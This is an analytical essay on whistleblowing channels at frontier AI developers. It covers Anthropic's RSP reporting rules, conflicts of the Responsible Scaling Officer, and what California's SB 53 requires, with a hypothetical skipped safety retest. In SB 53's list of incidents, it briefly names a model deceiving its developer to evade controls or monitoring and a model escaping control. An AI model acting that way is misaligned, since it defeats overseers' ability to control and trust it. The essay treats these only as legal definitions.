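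Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the largest change, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July but did not change the wording on noncompliance reports.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of report | Anonymous | Anonymous or identified |
| Recipient | The RSO | A choice that includes the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO |
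| Report about the RSO's conduct | A mechanism for escalating it to one or more directors | At least one recipient must be a director |
| What Anthropic investigates | Reported breaches and any it finds in other ways | Reported breaches |
| What it documents | Corrective action on substantiated reports | Every report and the findings |
| Regular news for the board | Substantial cases and overall trends | Quarterly updates on reports, substantiated or not |
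| Urgent news for the board | Noncompliance that poses a material risk | Substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk |
| News for the public | Periodic information on internal reports | Possible notice of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk |

Most of these changes help reporters. Under version 2.2, the RSO gave the board its regular updates and could decide which cases were substantial, so an RSO who wrongly dismissed a report might never have had to mention it. Under version 3.0, the board also hears about dismissed reports, so a director can ask why a report was dismissed. However, the RSP doesn't specify how much detail the updates must contain, so an update of "four reports, none substantiated" might be enough.

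The updates may also arrive too late. If an employee files a report on 2 April, just after the board's update for the first quarter, the directors might not hear of it until the end of June. Anthropic promises to tell them promptly if it determines that a report is correct and involves a material safety risk. But it has to investigate first, and the RSP says the investigation must be prompt but sets no deadline.

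In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic said it would periodically release information on internal reports of possible noncompliance. Version 3.4 does not include this promise. Under it, Anthropic "may" tell the public about a serious breach once it has confirmed one, which it was already free to do. Outsiders therefore have no assurance of learning how many reports staff make or what happens to them.

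In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic also promised ways for staff to raise any issue related to the policy, including the overall risk of its models. The governance section of version 3.4 doesn't include this promise. Anthropic does ask for internal feedback on each Risk Report and passes it to the chief executive, the RSO and the board. That may be a good way to raise a broad worry about risk, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the feedback will be anonymous.

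### Using the channel

In a public discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee explained how he would report a concern. He said he would really just post it in a Slack channel, and was confident that colleagues would welcome it. If he felt he needed the formal reporting channel, he would use an internal short link, whose name he had to look up. The link led to a two-page policy with the address of a third-party platform.

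The form on that platform was open to anyone with the address, so staff could use it from a home computer or after leaving the company. A reporter could upload documents and exchange messages with the company. By default, the report went to the RSO, who was then McCandlish. A reporter who didn't trust him with it could send it to the board instead. The employee said he had clicked through to the text box but had not submitted a "nuisance report".

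This account suggests that the channel was reasonably easy to use, at least for someone already confident that it existed. But it comes from one employee, who said he had no concerns about how Anthropic was following its RSP. Someone with a serious complaint might have worried more that the company's servers could record their search for the short link.

He acknowledged that anonymity has limits. When asked about a report that only one person could have made, he said Anthropic could do little beyond its strong commitment not to retaliate. The example of the engineer and the launch review suggests he was probably right.

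Anthropic published its full reporting policy in December 2025. Reports went through NAVEX's platform to the RSO, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the RSO. In its first assessment, AIWI noted that Anthropic had written the policy for employees and directors, but that research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seemed able to use the channel. Giving outside evaluators access would be useful because they may be among the few people who know that a test went badly. The RSP promises a channel only to "Anthropic staff", so Anthropic could probably exclude outside evaluators without amending the RSP.

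The policy covered suspected breaches of the RSP, and AIWI stressed that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had not published its policies on lawbreaking and other misconduct, so outsiders couldn't check whether an employee who reported a crime would be treated the same as one who reported a late Risk Report.

Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March. Staff can now report by email as well as through the platform, and can choose from several senior leaders to receive the report. The company's Integrity and Compliance team manages the cases. Anthropic also tests the hotline periodically, which should reveal a broken form or an unmonitored inbox before an employee needs to use it.

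Reporting by email is convenient for people willing to give their names, but it is a poor choice for anonymous reporters because even an email from a private account can carry more identifying information than a web form.

The new case manager may help more. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example works at Anthropic, and the RSO was one of the eight people at the launch review. If her report went straight to him, he would read it knowing who objected in that meeting and perhaps how each of them argues. The Integrity and Compliance team could instead tell him only that someone alleges the tests were unfinished, and ask for the logs. This would protect her much better, but only if the team removes the identifying details.

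### Why a conversation is not a report

In the February 2026 revision, Anthropic introduced a way for employees to ask informally about possible RSP violations, separate from the formal channel. Anthropic doesn't count these conversations as reports. An employee who is unsure whether a delay breaks the rules can ask someone who knows, without accusing a colleague or starting an investigation.

This is sensible, because many apparent breaches will have an innocent explanation and staff would ask fewer questions if each one opened a case. But Anthropic's duties under the RSP begin when it receives a report. If the engineer only mentions the unfinished tests to a senior colleague, the RSP doesn't oblige anyone to investigate, write down what she said or include it in the quarterly update to the board.

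She may not realise this, because she has told a senior person about a possible breach and many people would call that reporting it. If the colleague reassures her and forgets about it, she may wait weeks for the result of an investigation that never began. The colleague also knows who asked, and may guess that she wrote any anonymous report she files later.

The distinction could matter even more if the company dismissed her. Anthropic promises to protect "reporters" from retaliation, but this less clearly covers someone who only asked a question. A formal report also creates a dated record, which would help her show that the company knew about her concern before it acted against her, while a conversation may leave her with only her own memory.

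Staff may raise most concerns informally, like the employee who said he would normally use Slack. If so, the board's quarterly updates cover only a small and unrepresentative share of concerns, mostly from people who distrusted the ordinary routes or had tried them without success. The directors could see no reports for a year and wrongly conclude that nobody had been worried about compliance.

Anthropic could reduce this problem without opening a case for every question. Whoever answers an informal inquiry could tell the employee that she hasn't yet made a report and explain how to make one. The company could also count the inquiries and give the board the total each quarter, without naming anyone.

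### The RSO as recipient

The main argument for sending reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is that the RSO knows what the policy requires and helps approve release decisions. If an engineer reports in the morning that a model due out that afternoon hasn't finished its tests, the RSO may be able to confirm this and stop the release within hours. A compliance officer would have to find an expert, work out whether the tests were required, and persuade someone with authority over the launch.

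The RSO also has several duties that could make it hard for them to judge a report fairly. Under version 3.4, the RSO approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, proposes changes to it and interprets it. The RSO and the chief executive together decide whether each risk assessment is adequate. The RSO is also the default recipient of reports, so a report that Anthropic released a model in breach of the RSP will often challenge something the RSO approved.

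Even an honest RSO could struggle to handle such a report well. Suppose he approved the release because he read the testing rule as allowing two tests to finish later. When the engineer objects, the RSO is likely to find his own reading persuasive because he has already relied on it. He also has the authority to settle what the rule means, so he could sincerely conclude that there was no breach and close the case.

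The requirement to offer another recipient helps because the engineer can send her report to an executive who doesn't work under the RSO. That executive has less reason to fear the RSO and may not have approved the release. But the executive may still need the RSO's help to interpret the policy, and almost certainly answers to the chief executive, who shares responsibility for the decision.

A director must be among the recipients when a report concerns the RSO's conduct. This clearly covers an allegation that the RSO hid a test result. It is less clear whether it covers one that the RSO approved a release because of an honest mistake about what the policy required. The engineer may not know whether the RSO was aware of the unfinished tests. If she describes the matter as a failure by the launch team, her report may go to the person who approved the release.

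Anthropic could fix this by treating any report that challenges a decision the RSO approved as a report about the RSO. This would send more cases to directors, including some trivial ones, but probably not enough to overwhelm them. The RSO could still explain the decision to whoever investigates it.

The RSP has no special rule for reports about the chief executive's conduct, although the chief executive approves Risk Reports with the RSO. An employee who believed that the chief executive had pressed for an unsafe release would have to send the report to someone who probably works for him, or contact a director outside the formal channel.

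### Who has held the posts

Anthropic co-founders McCandlish and Jared Kaplan have both served as RSO. McCandlish held the post at the time of the 2024 description, and AIWI named Kaplan as RSO in its first assessment. A co-founder has the standing to stop a launch, which a mid-level compliance officer may lack. But co-founders tend to have close ties to one another and a large financial stake in the company. A junior employee might reasonably hesitate to tell one founder that another had broken the rules.

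The alternative in 2024, reporting to the board instead of the RSO, had a similar weakness because the director responsible for these reports was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When a participant in the public discussion pointed this out, the employee agreed that contacting Daniela about Dario might be uncomfortable, though he thought it would be fine. He said he would suggest adding another director as an option. The policy published in December 2025 still named the president as the recipient of reports about the RSO.

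The February 2026 revision gave staff a wider choice of senior leaders to report to, but most of those leaders are part of management. The RSP's rule about directors doesn't guarantee that a report will reach someone independent of management either. The president is an executive who has also sat on the board, so Anthropic could satisfy the rule by sending her a report about the RSO.

How much this matters depends partly on the rest of the board. One sceptic in the 2024 discussion argued that people should assume a company's chief executive effectively chose its directors unless there is evidence to the contrary. Another participant replied that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to hold the company to its public mission, had formally selected one director, and that investors had probably selected another. The employee said the Trust would appoint a majority of the board from late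 that year.

Directors whom the Trust appoints would be natural recipients for reports about the RSO or the chief executive. They already hear about reports in the quarterly updates, but a director who receives the report itself and can question the reporter is better placed than one who reads management's summary weeks later. Anthropic could name one Trust-appointed director as a recipient and let NAVEX deliver reports to that director.

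Under the RSP, Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check whether the company investigated each report and told the board about it. But the review covers only procedure, so a reviewer might confirm that the RSO investigated the engineer's report and documented the findings without asking whether the findings were right.

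### Dangerous acts that the RSP permits

Anthropic investigates whether it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it doesn't promise to investigate whether a decision was dangerous. This matters more since version 3.0 of the policy, because that version removed many of the earlier limits on what Anthropic could train and release, and instead required it to analyse and disclose risk.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic didn't yet have it, the company had to pause training of any model at least as capable. An employee who saw such training continue could report a clear breach.

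Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It therefore commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though it may choose to pause in other cases.

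The effect on reporters is easiest to see in examples.

| What happened | Noncompliance under version 3.4? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic goes seven months without publishing a Risk Report | Yes |
| The chief executive and the RSO alone approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models | Yes, because the board and the Trust must also approve it |
| A Risk Report leaves out a test result that staff knew was important | Probably |
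| A team turns off a safeguard for two weeks, and the next Risk Report discloses it | Probably not |
| Anthropic misses a goal on its safety roadmap and says so | No |
| Anthropic releases a model that poses a serious risk, after following the approval procedure | No |

The safeguard example is the most awkward to report. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practices consistent with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. An employee who notices that a filter is off therefore has no clear breach to report that day. The breach may occur only months later, if Anthropic fails to disclose the change, and by then the filter may be back on.

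The engineer's complaint about unfinished tests also looks weaker under this version. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, so she may struggle to find a rule that required those two tests. Her case would be stronger if a Risk Report had stated that the tests were complete, because she could then report a false statement. But she was worried about the release.

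The rewrite did create some new things to report. Anthropic must now publish Risk Reports that describe its safeguards and explain why it accepts the remaining risk. An employee who knows that a Risk Report is misleading can use the channel to challenge it. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version, so many people could notice an error.

Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted reports to all its staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it reduced this to a minimum of 200 people, because some of the material was very sensitive, and promised everyone else with regular clearance a lightly redacted version. A noncompliance report that depends on a redacted passage could therefore come from as few as 200 people, or fewer if it shows knowledge of the underlying experiment.

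Some people see the rewrite as Anthropic excusing itself from promises that had become inconvenient. Its defenders reply that changing a policy through the proper procedure is different from violating it. They are right, and an employee could not reasonably report the new version as a breach of the old one. But this also means the channel can't prevent the policy from being weakened. If the board approves a looser rule before a risky release, the release complies with the policy, and Anthropic can truthfully tell the directors that nobody reported a breach.

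The October 2024 changes to the policy are a small example. In the first year, finishing a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline was a breach. After Anthropic extended the interval to six months, the same timing was usually compliant. The extension was probably reasonable, since rushed evaluations can be worse than late ones, but a reporter who thought six months was too long could not use the channel to argue that.

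Other channels may cover some concerns that fall outside the RSP. Anthropic has listed three internal channels for safety concerns, but the anonymous one is for violations of the RSP. An OpenAI researcher who thinks a pathogen filter is too weak can report it anonymously through the Integrity Line, even if the review that follows is informal. An Anthropic researcher with the same concern may have to give her name unless she can show that the weak filter breaches the RSP. Anthropic also handles its duties under SB 53 in separate documents, so a breach of those duties isn't necessarily a breach of the RSP.

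### The argument over publication

In 2024, more than a year before Anthropic published the full policy, outsiders asked who handled anonymous reports, what conduct the channel covered, and what the company would do if a report could have come from only a few people. Anthropic staff answered some of these questions and said that what the company did in practice mattered more than a document. One critic wanted Anthropic to publish the details but didn't consider it a high priority.

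The staff had a point, because a company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it, and one with a good culture can handle concerns well without a policy. The employee who described the channel believed that colleagues took safety concerns seriously when they were raised openly. If he was right, most staff would rarely need the anonymous form.

But people who need an anonymous channel are often those the ordinary culture has failed. They can't rely on a colleague's assurance that the channel works, and they need to know in advance who will read the report. An employee can also read a published policy at home or show it to a lawyer, without opening an internal page that may record the visit.

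The 2024 discussion is decent evidence for publication. Within a few replies, outsiders had learned that reports bypassing the RSO went to the chief executive's sister, and had asked for an alternative, which the employee agreed to suggest. Anthropic might have noticed the problem on its own, but it had built the channel that way, and outsiders could not have objected to a document kept inside the company.

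Outsiders can now read the channel's rules, but Anthropic no longer promises them regular information about the reports. The published policy does not show whether the channel works in practice. If how well the channel works matters more than its written rules, the number of reports and their outcomes would be more useful to publish than the policy.

### Freedom to criticise the company

An employee who thinks Anthropic mishandled her report may want to say so publicly. In the RSP, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could impede or discourage staff, former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause must allow them to raise such concerns and disclose that the clause exists. The same commitment appears in version 2.2 of the policy.

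Anthropic had not always allowed this. After OpenAI's exit agreements became a scandal in 2024, critics pointed out similar terms at Anthropic. McCandlish replied with a statement that another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed was the company's official position. He said Anthropic had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. The company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement could now say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point.

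Oliver Habryka, who had raised the issue, objected that the agreements had been clear. He said at least one had explicitly forbidden the signatory to mention the non-disparagement clause. McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement.

In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, the researcher confirmed that he signed a secret non-disparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He received a cash payment in return and had no equity for the company to threaten. In the discussion with McCandlish, he added that the agreement explicitly forbade him to mention it. After the public discussion began, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it did. The pressure on people leaving Anthropic was probably weaker than at OpenAI, where vested equity was at stake, but a secret clause still made it hard for outsiders to know why former staff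 were silent.

The current commitment is stronger than an assurance in a public discussion because Anthropic has to go through the board to change it. It covers disparagement but not confidentiality. A former employee can say that Anthropic ignored her warning about a model, but a confidentiality agreement may still stop her from publishing the test results that would show she was right.

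## The channels that California and the European Union require by law

OpenAI and Anthropic can change the rules they wrote for their own channels, but California law now requires some of those rules. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to let certain employees report anonymously, to update each reporter every month, and to share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires internal channels at far more companies and protects more kinds of people, but it lets each country decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

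SB 53 also makes more safety failures illegal. Previously, few laws protected the engineer who reported unfinished tests, because her employer had only broken a voluntary promise. A large developer must now publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping those tests breaks the law if the framework requires them. However, SB 53 has no clear penalty for a company that provides a bad channel or none at all.

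### What section 1107.1(e) requires

Section 1107.1(e) of the California Labor Code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces, requires the company to provide a channel. The subsection is three sentences long and leaves much to the company's discretion.

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A smaller frontier developer may not retaliate against the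 employees the law covers, but it doesn't have to give them a channel.

Outsiders can't always tell which developers are above the computing threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer on 26 January 2026, although Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the law.

The company has to open the channel only to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

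- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft or modification of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or unauthorised access to them, that causes death, injury or loss of property
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

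The employee must believe in good faith either that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting with no meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes falls in share prices as a form of damage and lawful activity by the federal government as a source of risk.

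The company must send each person who makes a report a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response. An anonymous reporter can receive these updates only if the channel lets the company reply, so a third-party platform with a case number and password would be enough, unlike a box for unsigned letters. SB 53 sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation, and it does not specify when the updates may stop.

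At least once a quarter, the company must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. This seems to mean the reports themselves and not just a count of them, though a company might argue that a summary is enough. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Read literally, however, the law doesn't forbid the company to do so, or prevent the accused from being the person who receives the report in the first place. A court might well decide that such a process was not "reasonable", the only general standard the law sets.

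### A report about a skipped test

Suppose a large developer's published framework requires outside specialists to retest a model's biological-weapons safeguards whenever the company changes them. The company changes a filter on 29 July 2026 and releases the model on 3 August without the retest. On 10 August a safety evaluator reports this anonymously and names the head of product, an officer of the company, as the person who waived the test.

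Her report alleges a violation of SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. She doesn't have to show that the filter endangers anyone, let alone more than 50 people. The attorney general could sue the company for up to $1 million over the skipped test.

| Date | What the company must do | Who may see the report or update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Accept the report | Whoever the company has chosen as recipient |
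| By 10 September | Send the first update | The evaluator |
| By 30 September | Share the report and its responses for the third quarter | Officers and directors, but it need not include the head of product |
| By 10 October, 10 November and 10 December | Send further updates | The evaluator |
| By 31 December | Share reports and responses for the fourth quarter | The same officers and directors |

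These dates assume that the company counts months from the day of the report and uses calendar quarters, neither of which SB 53 specifies. If the company had already circulated the third quarter's reports on 5 August, it might claim to have met its obligation for that quarter and hold the evaluator's report until 31 December, 143 days after she filed it. The model would by then have been on the market for almost five months, and section 1107.1(e) does not require the company to run the missing test in the meantime.

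Naming the head of product affects who reads the report. If the evaluator had written only that "product leadership" waived the test, the head of product would probably have received her report in September along with the other officers. She could still have named him in October, in reply to an investigator's question, and the exclusion would have applied from then on, but he might already have read her first message.

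She could also be mistaken through no fault of her own. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If it dropped the retest on 28 July, it could wait until 27 August to publish the change. She might then report on 10 August that the company had broken a rule that no longer existed. She would still have used the channel properly, because the law requires only good faith.

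### If the reporter or the harm were different

If the evaluator were a contractor, the company wouldn't have to let her use the channel, and SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her if someone found out who she was. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before passing it. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also covers only employees. Ganz and Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that a good lawyer could bring some contractors within SB 53, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks a court might treat someone who works full-time for one company on long contracts as an employee. Most contractors would not want to depend on either argument.

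Leaving out contractors matters because developers often hire them to do red-teaming and safety evaluations. Ganz and AIWI founder Koch add that legislators cut protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. A developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop such an organisation from warning a regulator about a catastrophic risk.

An engineer who works on the billing system and learns about the skipped test probably isn't a covered employee either, so the company need not open the channel to her. But she has much the same protection as the evaluator, because section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. She can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The Institute for Law &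 AI infers that section 1102.5 would also protect her if she reported through the anonymous channel with the company's permission, because the people who run the channel have authority to investigate.

Her position would be much worse if nobody had skipped a test and she just thought the model was dangerous. SB 53 protects reports of a danger that involves no violation of law, but only when a covered employee makes them.

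Finally, suppose the evaluator is a covered employee and the company ran every test, but she believes the model could help a poisoner kill about 20 people. The company doesn't have to accept her report, and SB 53 doesn't protect her for making it. The same is true if she fears that a criminal could use the model to carry out a $5 billion cyberattack that he directs himself, because the law counts cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

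In practice, the threshold of 50 deaths may not be sharp. Few people could be confident that a poison would kill 20 people but could not kill 60, and the law covers foreseeable risks, even when they are not the most likely outcome. An evaluator who honestly estimated between 5 and 500 deaths could probably report the risk in good faith.

### The narrow class of employees

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objected that SB 53 leaves out many well-qualified people, including consultants, external auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address critical safety incidents. She also argued that people should be able to report a concern before it results in such a dramatic incident. The second objection seems mistaken, because whether an employee is covered depends on the employee's duties, not on whether an incident has happened.

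How many people the law leaves out depends on how courts read it. Theft of model weights is a critical safety incident if it causes loss of property, so anyone who works on information security could arguably be a covered employee. A narrower reading would include only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI notes, in favour of a limited class, that people with these duties are probably best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

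But an anonymous channel is hard to limit to covered employees, because the company can't tell whether one of them wrote a given report. It could give the form's address only to covered employees, but then each report would have few possible authors. If 80 of a company's 2,000 employees were covered, receiving a report would by itself rule out the other 96% as its author. The Institute warns that restricting access would make reporters easier to identify, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who they are.

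The better option is to open the channel to everyone and treat every report as if it came from a covered employee. The company would have to send a few more monthly updates than the law requires, but its covered employees would be much harder to identify, and it would also hear from people the law doesn't cover, such as a billing engineer.

### The high bar for danger

The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths unprecedented. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant harm to a single person. The Institute also worries about the "single incident" requirement, because a model might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and places without any one incident meeting the threshold. Employees who have to work out whether their concern qualifies may not report it.

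Supporters of the law can reply that most employees who report won't need to meet this threshold. Any employee can report a violation, and SB 53 created many new duties that a developer can violate. A large developer must follow its framework, publish a report with each new model, avoid materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. An employee who knows that the developer failed in one of these duties has a simpler case than one who must estimate deaths.

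This is a good reply for the evaluator with the skipped test, but it helps less when the framework is vague. The framework can be vague because the company writes it, and the law prescribes its topics but not its standards. An employee can more easily report a breach of "We will retest safeguards after every change" than a breach of "We will conduct appropriate testing." A company that wanted fewer reports could write a vaguer framework, so the duty to follow it protects employees best at companies that make the most specific commitments.

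Ganz and Koch argue that the law puts too much of the burden of reporting danger on staff, because a developer generally doesn't have to report the specifics of a risk, or act on it, until harm has occurred. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. For most other dangers, the state may depend on an employee willing to risk her job by reporting them.

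### What "reasonable" might mean

SB 53 requires a "reasonable internal process" but doesn't define it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company might have its own lawyers run the channel, or give it to an executive who might be the subject of a report. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), from the California legal publisher CEB, advises that channels should be accessible and confidential, and that trained staff should monitor them. This advice is sensible but not binding, and SB 53 doesn't direct any agency to write a binding definition.

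One advantage of a vague standard like "reasonable" is that a judge can consider whether an employee could safely have used the channel, whereas a company can satisfy a checklist with a form that nobody trusts. SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. However, a judge can assess a channel this way only after somebody sues.

### What quarterly circulation exposes

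The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly sharing of reports the channel's most important feature, because it lets the board oversee both the concerns and the people who handle them. If only the recipient saw the evaluator's report, a recipient who wanted to protect the launch could suppress it.

But sharing the report also lets many more people guess who wrote it. If the company has 10 officers and 8 directors, 17 people may read the evaluator's report even if the head of product is excluded. Several of them probably know the safety team, and one may have been in the room when he waived the test. Any of the 17 could tell him about the report.

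The company could reduce this risk by removing identifying details before it circulates the report. It is uncertain whether circulating the edited report would count as sharing "the disclosures". I think it should, because otherwise a law meant to encourage anonymous reports would require companies to help expose the people who make them.

### If the company identifies the reporter

If the company works out that the evaluator made the report and dismisses her, she must show that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. These rules favour employees, but her case is still harder to prove because she hid her name.

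A covered employee who sues can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider whether refusing would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, the court may require the company to pay her legal fees. Luskin criticises the law for not spelling out back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and expects further litigation over what an employee can recover. The law preserves remedies under other California laws, so the omission may matter less than Luskin fears.

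A more serious problem is that SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the channel than for protection from retaliation. A covered employee may file a report if she believes it in good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she also has "reasonable cause to believe" it. If the evaluator had only heard at lunch that the team skipped the retest, and had seen no records, she might meet the first standard and fail the second. The company would have to take her report and update her every month, but she might have no claim under SB 53 if it then dismissed her.

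SB 53 may also leave some internal reports unprotected because of who receives them. It protects a disclosure to someone with authority over the reporter or to "another covered employee" who can investigate or correct the problem. A compliance officer who opens hotline reports may be neither. Section 1102.5 fills this gap for violations, because it covers disclosures to any employee with authority to investigate. An evaluator who reported a danger but no violation to such an officer would have to rely on a court reading SB 53 broadly.

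Covered employees can also report directly to the attorney general or a federal authority, and a developer may not use a contract to stop them. This solves only part of the problem with confidentiality agreements, because journalists are not protected recipients, and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". Unlike the Dodd-Frank Act after *Digital Realty*, SB 53 protects people who report only inside the company.

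California's attorney general must keep a whistleblower hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review of the call, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of existing law. The hotline may therefore offer more privacy than the Institute for Law & AI suggests when it describes the external channels as having no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality. The duty does not make callers anonymous and may not last beyond the initial review, but SB 53 does not impose even this duty on a company's own channel.

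### What happens if there is no channel

SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million don't clearly apply to a company that fails to provide a channel. The attorney general can seek them when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its framework. This list doesn't include failing to provide a channel, and the duty to provide one is in the Labor Code, outside the chapter that these penalties enforce.

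The Institute for Law & AI cites fines of up to $10,000 for violating the Labor Code's whistleblower protections. It is unclear whether these fines apply to the duty to provide an anonymous channel, since the provision the institute cites is part of section 1102.5. Even if they do, $10,000 is about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

A covered employee might be able to sue over a violation of section 1107.1, which includes the duty to provide a channel. The court can award lawyers' fees if the suit succeeds, and can issue an order if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. But the provisions on court orders seem to be written for retaliation cases, and a judge might hesitate to use them to redesign a channel. An employee who sued for the right to report anonymously would also usually have to give her name in a public lawsuit.

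The attorney general may have a better way to enforce the channel requirement if the company describes the channel in its framework, which it might well do because the framework must cover internal governance. Failing to run the channel would then be a failure to follow the framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A company could avoid that penalty by leaving the channel out of its framework.

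There is no well-known case of anyone enforcing the channel duty. That isn't strong evidence that companies comply, because the law is new and a complaint could end in a private settlement. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised figures on the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. Reports that stay inside a company won't appear in those figures.

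### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies compare

SB 53 doesn't require either company to publish the rules of its channel, so a gap in a published policy doesn't prove a breach. Without further information, though, staff and outsiders can rely only on what the published policy says.

| What SB 53 requires | OpenAI's policy of January 2026 | Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
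| Anonymous reporting by covered employees | Yes, for all personnel | Yes, for all staff |
| Reports of SB 53 violations and catastrophic danger | Yes | Only if the matter may also breach the RSP |
| Monthly updates to the reporter | One within 30 days for misconduct; a closing message for safety concerns | No commitment |
| Quarterly sharing with officers and directors | No commitment | Quarterly updates to the board |
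| No duty to share with an accused officer or director | A conflict check for misconduct, but no rule on who sees reports about leaders | A director among the recipients if the report concerns the RSO, but no general rule on accused leaders |

AIWI found that OpenAI met the law's core requirements but had not explicitly committed to four other measures: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, a yearly notice of employees' rights, and a separate route for reports about senior leaders. Two of these gaps may be smaller than they seem. A company can display the notice at all times in the workplace instead of sending it yearly, provided new and remote staff also receive it. The law doesn't require a separate route for reports about leaders, although having one would be a good idea.

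The policy's omission of monthly updates matters more, especially for AI Safety Concerns. If OpenAI took from 10 August to 20 November to review a covered employee's warning of catastrophic danger, SB 53 would require updates by 10 September, 10 October and 10 November. Under the policy alone, she might hear nothing until the review ended. OpenAI may send monthly updates in practice, but an employee who has heard nothing for six weeks needs to know whether an update is overdue.

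OpenAI does better on who may report. AIWI noticed that its policy doesn't restrict anonymous reports under SB 53 to particular employees, and took this to suggest that OpenAI treats everyone as covered. That inference may be too strong, since OpenAI may run one hotline for all purposes, but either explanation is equally good for anonymity.

Anthropic's main gap is in what staff may report. Its published channel covers only breaches of the RSP, but Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If that framework required the skipped retest but the RSP didn't, the evaluator would be reporting an alleged breach of California law that the published channel doesn't cover.

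Anthropic may well accept such a report through the same platform, or under its separate, unpublished policies on lawbreaking. Covered employees should know from the notice of their rights, but outsiders can't check. Anthropic could make this clear by stating in its published policy that the channel also accepts reports under SB 53.

In other respects the RSP goes further than the law. SB 53 implies that there will be an investigation but sets no standard for it, and it lets a serious report wait for the next quarterly circulation. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to act promptly on serious reports.

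### The EU Whistleblower Directive

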